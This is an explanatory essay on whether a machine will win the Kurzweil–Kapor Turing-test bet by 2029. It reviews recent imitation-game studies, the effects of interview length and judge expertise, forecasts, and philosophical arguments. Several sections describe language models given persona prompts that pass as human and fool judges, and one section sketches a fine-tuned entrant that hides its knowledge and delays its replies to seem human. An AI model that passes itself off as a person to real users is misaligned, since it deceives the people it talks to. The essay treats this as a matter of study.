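### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because models have much less Finnish to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They predicted in their preregistration that judges would do better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2.

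Thirty-six people recruited through Tampere University completed the test online in May 2026. Each judged one game while playing the human in another. The judge typed a question, saw the person's and the model's answers together, and said which was human. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time limit.

The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own persona prompt. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves some sentences incomplete and sometimes forgets details. So at least one newer model could work out much of what it takes to seem human, which Bergen had doubted. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human foil's answer. They admit that this may have helped the model, since judges could no longer use length as a clue.

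Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 wrong. The other 3 counted as undecided because the judges chose the lowest confidence level. In the individual rounds, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times. The model therefore passed by the preregistered criterion, but the sample is small. If Finnish judges could find the human in 65% of games, a study of this size would fail to detect that ability about half the time. The researchers also reported no comparison with a weak program like ELIZA, so the final verdicts alone can't show that the judges could catch any machine.

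The judges' reasons are better evidence that the model misled them. In 23 rounds, a judge cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer, so only 2 of these verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. These judges noticed a real difference between the answers but had an outdated idea of what a language model can do.

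Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, or tested known weaknesses of language models. The first result slightly supports Kapor's view, as does an earlier test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen cite. There, a model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

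### Speech and group chats

Human judges have been more accurate in some other formats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse by voice, they were right 73% of the time. The bet allows only text, so its computer avoids the difficulty of conversing by voice.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) tested group conversation. They put 17 people and 19 programs based on language models into online rooms of four for three-minute chats, without telling anyone how many of the four were human. Afterward, every participant, including the programs, had to say which of the others were people. The humans were 72% accurate and the programs 47%.

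The 72% is hard to interpret. The researchers write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. But they also report that only half of the participants people named as human were human, and that people identified 66% of the humans. These figures make more sense if the 72% is the share of individual labels that were correct.

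Suppose a judge labels 100 candidates, 28 of them human. She correctly identifies 18 of the humans, misses the other 10, and mistakes 18 of the 72 machines for humans. Those 28 mistakes give her an accuracy of 72%, the same as if she had called every candidate a machine. Her labels still contain some information, because she accepts about 64% of the humans as human and only 25% of the machines. On this reading, people in the Turing Hotel could tell humans from machines fairly well, but less well than a comparison of 72% with a baseline of one in eight suggests.

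The programs also made the task easier by writing too much. The humans' messages averaged 5.3 words. The programs' messages were on average more than three times as long, and the programs sent about 3.5 times as many. The humans made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the programs. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do against stronger models with a persona that keeps their replies short.

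## Whether short-test results carry over to two hours and chosen judges

Language models have passed three-party tests of up to 15 minutes, but a judge in the bet questions each candidate for two hours. Jones and Bergen's judges also split their 15 minutes between two candidates, exchanging a median of 22 messages with each. At the same overall rate, a judge who talks to one candidate for two hours would exchange about 350 messages. The table lists the main differences between that test and the bet.

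| | 15-minute test | Bet | Change probably helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per candidate | About 7.5 minutes | 2 hours | The judges |
| Judges | Online workers | 3 people chosen by the committee | The judges, if the committee picks experienced people |
| Human foils | 1 | 3 | Unclear |
| Conversations | Side by side | Separate interviews | The machine |
| Verdict | Pick the human | Label each candidate, then rank all four | Unclear |
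| Machine | A model and prompt chosen by the researchers | Any computer the caller provides | The machine |

With three foils, a judge sees more of how people vary, but the machine only has to match the middle one. The verdicts also differ. Picking the more human of two candidates, as judges do in a three-party test, resembles the bet's rank test more than its determination test, in which a judge may call every candidate a machine. Judges in an earlier two-party test mistook about a third of the real people for machines. We therefore can't directly infer from a three-party win rate how often a judge in the bet would call the machine human.

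### Tests with more time

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 judges each questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on separate laptops, and 36 correctly identified the human. The researchers also ran 37 rounds of Turing's opening game, in which a man imitates a woman, and the men fooled 21 judges. They follow Copeland's reading of Turing, which requires the machine to fool judges as often as the men do. GPT-4-Turbo had fooled only one judge in the first test, so it failed badly by that standard.

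Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that shorter time limits may explain why other researchers reported passes. Their games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as Jones and Bergen's longer test. A few ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in those too. Duration had no significant effect on accuracy, but accuracy barely varied, since judges gave only one wrong verdict against the machine. The games between men and women averaged 24 minutes, and judges still did no better than chance, so the extra time apparently wasn't enough to expose a good imitator.

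The model and its prompt are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and its prompt called for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student chatting online. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt called for slang and very short replies. The Canterbury prompt also told the model to wait before answering, but a language model can't control when the software delivers its text. Unless the software added a delay, fast replies could have exposed the model. In Jones and Bergen's tests, the related model GPT-4o, without a persona, lost almost four-fifths of its five-minute games, so a model of this generation can evidently fail without a long interview.

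Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reported a similar failure in 2025. He ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp, each about seven minutes long, and the judges identified the machine in nine. If they had been guessing, the probability of exactly nine correct answers would have been 10/1,024, or 0.98%. (Temtsin and colleagues wrongly describe this figure as the probability that ChatGPT-4 passes.) The result is good evidence that the judges weren't guessing, but ten tests are too few to measure their accuracy precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Giunti (2025) disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that the model fails. The judges said they recognized the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person, a fault that a persona prompt can correct.

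Comparing these studies with Jones and Bergen's can't isolate the effect of time, because the models and prompts also changed. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) tested the same model in two formats. In the simple format, judges chatted with the model for two minutes and said whether it was human. In the enhanced format, they had five minutes to question the model and a person side by side. With a persona prompt, judges were right 44% of the time in the simple format (18 of 41) and 71% in the enhanced format (22 of 31).

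However, the second format also added a quiz to exclude inattentive people and a bonus for correct answers, which went to both the judge and the human foil, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the three extra minutes. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, also had only about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen tested. The study shows that a stricter format can help judges identify a weak model, but it didn't test whether two hours would be enough to identify a a strong one.

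### From 5 minutes to 15

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, judges were slightly more accurate in longer games overall, but the difference was not significant. They were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa (p = 0.01) and less accurate in longer games against ELIZA (p = 0.04).

These results are hard to interpret because judges could stop whenever they had made up their minds. A judge who quickly sees through ELIZA will probably stop early and be right, while a puzzled judge will continue and is more likely to be wrong. Judges would then be less accurate in longer games even if extra time helped everyone. In the 15-minute test nobody could stop early, and the number of messages had no detectable relation to accuracy for any machine. Hager and colleagues gave transcripts of the five-minute games to automatic judges and also found no simple relation between length and accuracy.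 The accuracy of one such judge, Claude Opus 4.6, varied between 59% and 86% across groups of transcripts of different lengths, without rising steadily, and the groups with the longest conversations were small.

LLaMa with the persona is the only language model that played online workers at both lengths. It won 90 of 139 games at 5 minutes (65%) and 84 of 151 at 15 minutes (56%). This fall of 9 points is not statistically significant. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/139 + 1/151)), or about 0.058, where 0.6 is the win rate across all 290 games. The fall is therefore about 1.6 standard errors (0.091/0.058), and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 20.

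ELIZA's win rate among online workers also fell, from 27% to 17%. Chance could easily explain either fall alone, but it explains both less convincingly (z is about 2.3 for the two together, treated as independent). Something probably helped the judges in the second study, though not necessarily the extra time. Each participant judged four games in the five-minute study but only two in the longer one, and Rahimov and colleagues point out that judges in the five-minute tests became less accurate as they played more rounds. Jones and Bergen found this effect only among the online workers, the group compared here. Because the same people took part in several games, the results were not fully independent, and the true uncertainty may be larger than these figures imply.

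This comparison gives little basis for predicting the results of two-hour games. Going from 5 to 15 minutes triples a game's length, and going from 15 minutes to two hours nearly triples it twice more. If LLaMa's win rate falls 9 percentage points with each tripling, it would win about 38% of two-hour games. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead gives a range of 17% to 60%. Assuming an equal drop for each tripling is also arbitrary.

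### When more questions help

A longer test makes a judge more likely to pick whichever candidate usually seems more human, even if that is the machine. Suppose the judge compares the candidates after every exchange and finally chooses the one that seemed more human in most exchanges. If the machine has a 45% chance of seeming more human in each exchange, it wins 37% of games with 11 exchanges but only 9% of games with 175. If its chance is 55%, it wins 63% of the short games and 91% of the long ones.

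GPT-4.5 with the persona may belong to the second case, since judges picked it as the human over the real person in 73% of games. Judges in the Finnish test who relied on colloquial language were also usually wrong, and two hours of colloquial messages could make such a judge more confident in the wrong answer. The time would help only if the judge stopped trusting colloquial language as a clue or tried another approach.

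A better reason to expect long interviews to be harder for machines is that rare mistakes have more chances to appear. If 1% of a machine's messages contain an error that would expose it to an attentive judge, it has a 10% chance of making at least one such error in 11 messages and an 83% chance in 175. A judge with two hours can also return to a suspicious answer, repeat a question in different words, or try the bizarre messages that few people sent in Jones and Bergen's tests but that worked best. Kurzweil found such errors in Eugene Goostman within ten messages, but a stronger model might make its first comparable mistake after an hour.

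Long interviews will also tire people, and each judge in the bet has eight hours of them per trial. Rahimov and colleagues worried about fatigue even in nine-minute sessions. A tired judge may miss a contradiction, and a tired foil may become careless or start giving one-word answers, which would make the machine look better by comparison because it doesn't tire. The committee could reduce this problem by spreading the interviews over several days and varying the order in which each judge meets the candidates.

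### Keeping a life story consistent

Over two hours, a machine would also have to invent much more of a life. Each new claim can conflict with any earlier one, so 20 claims form 190 pairs that might contradict each other, and 200 claims form 19,900. A candidate might say early on that she grew up without a car, and an hour later describe her father driving her to school. An attentive judge could look for such contradictions by asking several different questions about the same period of her life.

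Storing the earlier conversation shouldn't be a problem for current models. Two people typing nonstop at 40 words a minute each would produce fewer than 10,000 words in two hours. *Who are you?* used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model that could accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A model can therefore receive the complete transcript before every reply, while a human foil who invents a history has to remember it. But the model may still fail to make good use of facts in the transcript.

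The Personal Imitation Game, the experiment in *Who are you?*, provides some evidence of this. The researchers built a system to imitate one of themselves, using his autobiography, a personality test and messages he had exchanged over ten years. Twenty of his friends and colleagues then chatted with both him and the system for up to ten minutes, without knowing that an AI was taking part, and 13 of them picked the real man. If they had all guessed, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about a quarter of the time, so the experiment is too small to show whether they could tell the difference.

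These judges had known the man for between 2 and 13 years, an advantage that judges in the bet won't have, but the rules largely prevented them from using it. They had to discuss a set topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the researchers wanted to exclude questions like what one friend had given another for a birthday. With free questioning, the judges might have done much better. A machine in the bet has an easier task in one respect, because it plays an invented person and no judge can say from personal knowledge that it got him wrong.

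The judges' comments suggest what might go wrong over a longer period. One noticed that the system had used the phrase "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, although the researchers had told it not to repeat messages. Others complained about too many emojis, vague answers and a failure to react when insulted. The real man mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, and the friend took this as a sign that he was genuine. The system saw the same exchange but did not take up the subject.

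A habit that appears three times in ten minutes would appear 36 times in two hours at the same rate, so a persona could fail by being repetitive even if it never contradicted itself. This evidence comes from one system, built on a model that Google has since withdrawn, and the system's detailed description of the man's writing style may have contributed to the repetition. It doesn't show how well a current model would keep up a simpler persona. None of these experiments measured whether a model stays consistent for an hour or more, so the most obvious difficulty of the bet's format is still largely untested.

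### Experienced judges

The choice of judges could matter more than the length of the interviews. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to read English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance, labeling 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Five readers who often used them for writing judged the same articles, and they caught 93% of the machine-written ones and mislabeled only about 4% of the human ones.

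The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in all, half of them machine-written, and their majority vote was wrong only once. Russell and colleagues gave them no training or feedback. One reader had done almost perfectly in a first trial, so the researchers looked for four more with a similar background, and all four did well. This suggests that the skill comes with a certain kind of experience, and that a committee could find people who have it.

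But judging an article is very different from judging a chat. The experienced readers relied heavily on words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and on formulaic sentences and conclusions. A model playing a persona that answers in five words has little chance to produce any of these. Russell and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of writing, including social media posts.

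A two-hour interview would give an experienced judge more text to assess. At seven words per message, a candidate who sends 175 messages writes about 1,200 words, more than any of the articles contained. Unless the committee limits the length of messages, the judge can also ask for a few paragraphs about a first job or a bad holiday, which Jones and Bergen's 300-character limit made impossible. A candidate who refuses every such request may look suspicious, though a human foil could refuse too.

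A judge's experience with AI writing can go out of date. One of the five experienced readers caught 93% of paraphrased articles by GPT-4o but only 17% of articles by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro model, because this reader took informal writing as a sign of a human author. When the researchers also had o1-Pro disguise its style, the same reader caught none. The other four remained accurate, so the majority vote hardly changed. On a panel of three, however, two judges with the same outdated idea would be enough for the machine to pass the determination test.

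Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from experience with language models. But their survey relied on self-reported knowledge, and using a chatbot to answer questions differs from editing its prose every day. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average, though they were close to guessing. A committee that wants good judges should therefore test candidates instead of asking them how good they are.

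Temtsin and colleagues excluded students of computer science and philosophy from the games against the machine, partly because Turing said in 1952 that a judge should not be an expert on machines. The bet's rules have no such restriction.

Hager and colleagues' results also suggest that judges could improve. They trained a small language model on transcripts labeled with the correct answers, and it then identified the human conversation in 78% of new pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. A program that used only the frequency of individual words did no better than chance, so the model must have used other differences, perhaps in how people build sentences or respond to each other. Judges might learn to spot some of these differences by practicing and seeing the correct answers. But a program can weigh hundreds of faint clues at once, which people may never learn to do.

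### An experiment that could answer the question

Jones and Bergen suggest several follow-up studies, including tests of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, and rewards for correct answers. To separate the effect of time from the effect of skill, researchers could use one current model with one persona prompt throughout and compare three groups:

- ordinary judges who have 15 minutes with each candidate
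- ordinary judges who have two hours with each candidate
- experienced judges who have two hours with each candidate

The researchers should assign the ordinary judges to the two game lengths at random, and select the experienced judges by testing them on transcripts of other games. Each judge would question one person and one machine, and nobody would take part twice. The two-hour judges could record a provisional verdict every 15 minutes, which would show when they changed their minds and whether they were right to do so. About 40 extra games per group against a weak program would show whether the judges were paying attention.

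An equivalence test with a range of 40% to 60% would need about 215 games per group to have an 80% chance of passing a machine that truly wins half its games. This assumes the usual 5% error rate, which gives (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25/0.10² ≈ 214. Groups of this size would also usually reveal a 14-point difference between two game lengths or two kinds of judge. Reliably detecting a fall as small as LLaMa's 9 points would take about 460 games at each length.

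Three groups of 215 would require about 2,700 hours of people's time, not counting the games against the weak program, because a two-hour interview with each candidate takes four hours of the judge's time and two of the foil's. At $30 an hour, this would cost about $82,000, roughly four times the stake of the bet.

A smaller study could measure the machine's chances in the bet's format. If about 100 selected judges each interviewed one machine and three foils for the full eight hours, the study could estimate how often the machine fools a judge, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Even if the machine fooled exactly half of the judges, its chance of passing a single determination test could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

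## Predicted dates and the chances that the bet pays out

Nobody has yet measured how well a current machine performs in two-hour interviews, so people predicting when a machine will pass have had to rely on judgment. They also had different tests in mind, which explains some of their disagreement.

Turing gave different dates for two versions of the test. In 1950 he predicted that by about 2000 a program could fool three average judges in ten in a five-minute game. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing thought a machine would stand no chance for at least 100 years. The two forecasts are compatible, because a program could do that well in five minutes long before it could withstand every kind of question.

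Turing's first forecast was too early, since no program had a serious claim to that level before Eugene Goostman in 2014. His second now looks too late, because Jones and Bergen's judges, who could ask anything, picked GPT-5 as the human over a real person in 59% of 15-minute games, 26 years before the earliest date he gave. But if Turing meant a long contest with determined judges, the second forecast could still be right.

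Kurzweil's date has hardly moved in 27 years. He says he first named 2029 in 1999, according to RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). AI Impacts quotes his 2005 book as expecting a pass "by the end of the 2020s", and he kept the date in his 2024 book. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported in May 2026 that he now thinks it may prove conservative. His forecast will be easy to score under the bet's terms, but elsewhere he usually refers only to "the Turing test", so people could argue about whether he was right whatever happens.

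Kurzweil recalled that his date alarmed people in 1999 and that Stanford held a conference of 1,000 people to discuss it. By his account, the attendees agreed that a machine would pass but expected it to take about 100 years. He didn't say what test they had in mind.

Skeptics have rarely predicted when a machine will pass the test. Kapor predicted only that it wouldn't happen by 2029. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would not arrive by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and that other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the wager alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's, but Musk had not replied. Marcus's terms required the machine to perform tasks such as converting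 arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. It didn't have to pass for a person, so either Marcus or Kapor could win his bet while the other loses.

In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, defining AGI by a demanding Turing test (Samotsvety, 2023). The machine competes against human foils from the top 5% who can consult experts, and it passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the foils. With three foils, it would have to beat only one, while the bet requires it to match or beat two. However, Samotsvety's foils would be much stronger opponents. A single outcome can't show that the 31% estimate was wrong, though a pass would be stronger evidence against it than a failure.

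### The forecasting platforms

Metaculus collects probability estimates from its members. On Manifold, people trade shares in possible outcomes, mostly with play money, and the price serves as a probability. Both sites have questions about the bet's test and about similar tests.

Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is the Metaculus question about the bet. Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers any test that meets a certain standard. Manifold's market *AGI When?* is the broadest of the three and is about when a machine that could pass such a test will exist.

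| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, on Metaculus | October 2025 | 85% | Completing the bet's test before 2030 |
| Metaculus, long test | October 2025 | Median of May 10, 2029 | A credible published report of a pass in any qualifying test |
| Manifold, winner of the bet | July 2025 | 60% | An announcement by the Long Now Foundation that Kurzweil won |
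| Manifold, bet's test | April 2025 | 58% | A pass in the Long Bets version by the end of 2029 |
| Manifold, capable machine | 2026 | Mean of 2038 | The existence of a machine able to pass a high-quality test |

Most of these forecasts predate Jones and Bergen's 15-minute results, which appeared in May 2026.

The long test on Metaculus requires at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. Both judges and foils must have an expert understanding of current AI and its weaknesses, and all of them must try to make the machine fail. But the pass mark is low, because the machine needs only at least half of the judges to rate it more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils, it can pass even if half of the judges name it as their best guess for the impostor, which is three times the rate expected from random guessing among six candidates. The bet has a stricter pass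 mark, but its judges and foils may know nothing about AI.

In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the date of this test was December 4, 2028, and by October it had moved five months later. Forecasters were very uncertain, and the middle half of the October forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033.

A median of May 2029 implies a chance only somewhat above 50% that a machine passes the long test by the end of that year, so the 85% that the same website gave the bet is surprising. Its members may expect a committee to choose judges who are much easier to fool than experts, and they may have assumed that a session is certain to take place. The 85% may also partly reflect old opinions, since the question gained only one forecaster between the Metaculus figures for September and October 2025.

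Manifold had a market with the same wording as Barnett's question, and its traders put the chance at only 55%. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* lists that market and another on the bet's test, which stood at 52%. Manifold's traders and the forecasters on Barnett's question differed by 30 percentage points on what looks like the same question. Such a large gap is a reason not to treat either group's number as precise.

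The year shown in the *AGI When?* market is a mean, so it can be much later than the median. Suppose traders give a 60% chance to 2028 and 40% to 2049, the last year on offer, which they treat as "2049 or later". The median is 2028, but the mean is about 2036. In April 2025 the Manifold mean was 2031, although one trader added up the chances for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%. The mean has since been as late as 2046. These later dates may reflect doubts that anyone will hold a test, as well as doubts that a machine could pass. One trader sold his shares in 2026 because, he argued, somebody would have to bother to run the test and build a model that would deceive the judges.

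### From a capable machine to a win

The same doubts apply to the bet. For Kurzweil to win through a session, somebody must build a machine able to pass, somebody must enter it in a session under the agreed rules, and the machine must then pass.

Suppose the chance that a capable machine exists in time is 0.9. If it exists, the chance that somebody enters it in a valid session is 0.8. If that happens, the chance that it passes is 0.75. Kurzweil's chance of winning this way is then

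0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54.

These numbers are only an illustration, but someone could be almost sure that machines will be able to pass and still consider the bet close to even. Kapor wins if no machine is capable (10%), if a capable machine never enters a valid session (18%), or if one enters and fails (18%). With these numbers, most of his chance of winning comes from cases where he was wrong about what machines can do.

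The last factor depends heavily on how the committee combines the trials. A machine that seems exactly as human as the foils has a 59% chance of passing the rank test in at least two of three trials, but a 92% chance in at least one. Replacing 0.75 with these figures gives Kurzweil a 43% or 66% chance of winning, ignoring the determination test. A machine that seems more human than the foils would do better.

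Kapor could also concede without a session. If he did in a third of the cases where a capable machine exists but nobody enters it, Kurzweil's chance would rise from 54% to 60%. A less capable machine might also pass a panel of three judges by luck, which would add a little more. If the chance of a capable machine stays at 90%, we can reach the 85% on Metaculus only by assuming that such a machine would lead to a win about 94% of the time. That seems too high for a test whose organizers have not yet settled the number of trials a machine must pass.

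A forecaster can be right about the progress of machines and still receive no credit if the forecast depends on a contest that stops running. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* concerned the Loebner contest's prize for a program that passed in text. The median answer was July 2031, but the last contest took place in 2019, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

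### Finding a machine to enter

Companies train commercial assistants to say that they are AI, to be polite, and to refuse some requests. One Manifold trader argued that this makes the test a poor guide to the arrival of AGI, because a well-behaved machine would be easy to detect however intelligent it was. A judge can detect a model that never swears and avoids lying by trying to provoke it into doing either. Another trader predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so "by the letter, Kurzweil should lose".

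This prediction is too strong, since a persona prompt was enough to make commercial models pose as people in Jones and Bergen's tests and in the Finnish test. But a persona that lasts 15 minutes may not last two hours, because the judge has more time to find requests that bring back the assistant's usual manner. A person might also refuse to tell a cruel joke, though probably not in wording that many judges would recognize as a chatbot's.

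The more promising entrant is therefore a machine built for the purpose. A team could start from a model that anyone can download and modify, such as the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's tests, and train it further on ordinary human conversations so that it gives informal and sometimes ill-tempered replies by default. The team would not need a company's permission for each change, or depend on a commercial service that might become unavailable before the session, as GPT-4.5 did between Jones and Bergen's experiments.

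The model would also need software to delay its replies, as in Jones and Bergen's tests, and it would have to hide knowledge that the person it is imitating would be unlikely to have. If it poses as a bus driver and a judge asks about medieval Hungarian law, a correct three-paragraph answer would seem less human than "no idea".

It would be fair for Kapor to win because a machine was too clever. Kurzweil accepted in advance that a machine would have to hide its superior abilities, so a machine that doesn't hide them fails the test he agreed to. A Manifold trader also rejected the suggestion that such a win would violate the spirit of the bet, rightly noting that Kapor's essay is specifically about the difficulty of imitating a human.

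Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding a team to do this work. Whoever calls an early session must pay for it, but three trials require only 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils'. At $30 an hour, that time would cost less than $4,000. Paying the judges $200 an hour would raise the total to about $16,000, still less than the stake. Recruiting people, preventing cheating and building the entrant would cost more, but a company or university could easily afford it.

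Kurzweil has the clearest reason to find a team and call an early session, because a failure would not end the bet and he would learn which weaknesses to fix before 2029. His main risk is embarrassment, since a public failure would give Kapor's side its best evidence so far.

### The present standing of the bet

The bet remains open, with just over three years left. Kapor and Kurzweil's public page still showed no winner in April 2026. Since 2024, neither Kapor nor the Long Now Foundation appears to have publicly discussed holding a session or conceding. Kurzweil still repeats his date but doesn't appear to have announced a session either. Private preparations are possible, though the committee would eventually have to recruit judges and foils.

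The foundation may have little practice in running such an experiment. Wikipedia's *Long Now Foundation* describes a critique by the writer Gwern Branwen, who found that Long Bets attracted fewer than two bets a year on average and concluded that the project should close. He also found that the vast majority of expired predictions on the site had turned out false, so anyone could have profited by betting against all of them. This is little evidence that Kurzweil will win, even though Kapor is formally the predictor, because most predictions on such a site presumably claim that something will happen, while Kapor's claims that something won't.

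Kapor was also an emeritus member of the foundation's board in 2023, and the foundation would have to decide the result if he and Kurzweil disagreed. There is no sign that this connection has affected the bet, but it gives the foundation another reason to prefer that the bet be settled by a proper session or an agreement between the two men, rather than by its own ruling.

An agreement requires both men to be alive, and Kurzweil will be 81 at the deadline. One Manifold trader thought such questions were most likely to resolve through a concession without any test, and joked that this would cause chaos on the prediction markets. The resolution would depend on each question's wording. If Kapor conceded and the foundation announced Kurzweil as the winner, the Manifold market on the winner would resolve as yes, but a question about whether an AI completed the test should, read literally, resolve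 as no.

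## Whether conversation alone can show intelligence

A test session or a concession will decide who wins the bet, but not what a machine's conversation shows about its mind. Kurzweil thought that only a machine with human-level intelligence could pass a well-designed test. That claim depends on whether good enough conversation is evidence of thought, regardless of what produces it.

People who defend the test may be making any of three claims:

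- **Definition:** being intelligent simply means being able to pass.
- **Proof:** nothing could possibly pass without being intelligent, though something intelligent might fail.
- **Strong evidence:** a machine that passes is very probably intelligent, though it might conceivably not be.

The test is easiest to reject as a definition of intelligence. In *The Turing Test*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham Oppy and David Dowe imagine a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie. It would fail if a judge asked whether it was a machine, but that would hardly show that it couldn't think. Turing claimed only that passing was enough for intelligence, not that it was necessary.

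A single possible exception, however far-fetched, is enough to refute the claim that passing the test proves intelligence. Such exceptions don't refute the claim that passing is strong evidence of intelligence, because that claim is only about what is likely to happen in our world.

### Turing, Moor and Dennett in favor

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be certain that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, no one could be certain that anyone else thinks. Oppy and Dowe explain that Turing would have been satisfied if we had as much reason to believe that machines think as we have to believe that other people do.

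This is a good answer to someone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that the same words are equally good evidence from a person and from a machine. We know other people have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about grief, so it could probably write convincingly about grief whether or not it felt any.

The philosopher Paul Schweizer argued in 1998 that we can judge one person by a conversation only because we know what people in general have achieved, such as inventing languages and composing symphonies. He wanted a similar record for machines. Oppy and Dowe doubt that this is why we credit other people with intelligence, and small children seem to do so without knowing about such achievements.

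In 1976, the philosopher James Moor proposed that we treat a pass only as inductive evidence of thought, which later discoveries could outweigh. For example, we would have to reconsider if we found out that a person had secretly operated the machine by remote control. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes Moor's reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, since intelligence would explain why the machine converses well.

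Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a machine's conversation is better explained by its following a computational procedure than by intelligence. But both explanations could be true. For the first to count against the second, Stalker would have to show that nothing that follows a procedure can be intelligent.

The strength of Moor's evidence depends on how often unintelligent machines pass the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we give a machine a 10% chance of being intelligent before the test, and that an intelligent machine would pass 60% of the time. If an unintelligent machine would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the machine is intelligent to only about 18%. If an unintelligent machine would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises that probability to about 87%. A short test with casual judges can therefore be much weaker evidence than a harder test.

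Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that the unrestricted test was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", because it probes far more than it seems to. A judge might type, "My neighbor returned my ladder the day after I paid someone to clean the gutters. Wasn't that kind of him?" To answer well, a candidate has to know what people use ladders for, work out that this one came back too late, and notice the sarcasm. The judge can then ask about any of these or change the subject.

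Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that conversation is only one of the things intelligent beings do. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. Oppy and Dowe answer that conversation draws on many abilities useful elsewhere, such as memory, arithmetic and understanding the rules of games. They find it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at Turing's game and unable to do well at anything else.

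Their answer is convincing when the judge tests these abilities. But in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, so Dennett's argument gives little reason to treat a pass in those games as evidence of intelligence. A two-hour interview gives the judge far more opportunity to test these abilities, but the judge might not do so.

Some experimental evidence suggests that success at imitation goes with other abilities. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models imitate one another, with the imitated model acting as judge. The models' scores broadly matched their ranking on standard benchmarks. This may be partly because these judges asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human judges do. The experiment supports Dennett only indirectly,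 because no model had to pass for a person.

### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He was arguing against the behaviorist view that intelligence consists only in how something behaves or could behave.

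Block first improved the behaviorist's definition. If intelligence meant passing the test, a lucky pass would count, so he considered a disposition to respond sensibly instead. But a clever person who is paralyzed, or who pretends to be stupid, has no such disposition. He therefore settled on the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, which both of these people have. Then he described a machine that has this capacity too:

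1. Consider every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are enormously many, but the number is finite.
2. A team of programmers picks out every series that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The team stores all these conversations in the machine.
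4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues in this way until the hour is over.

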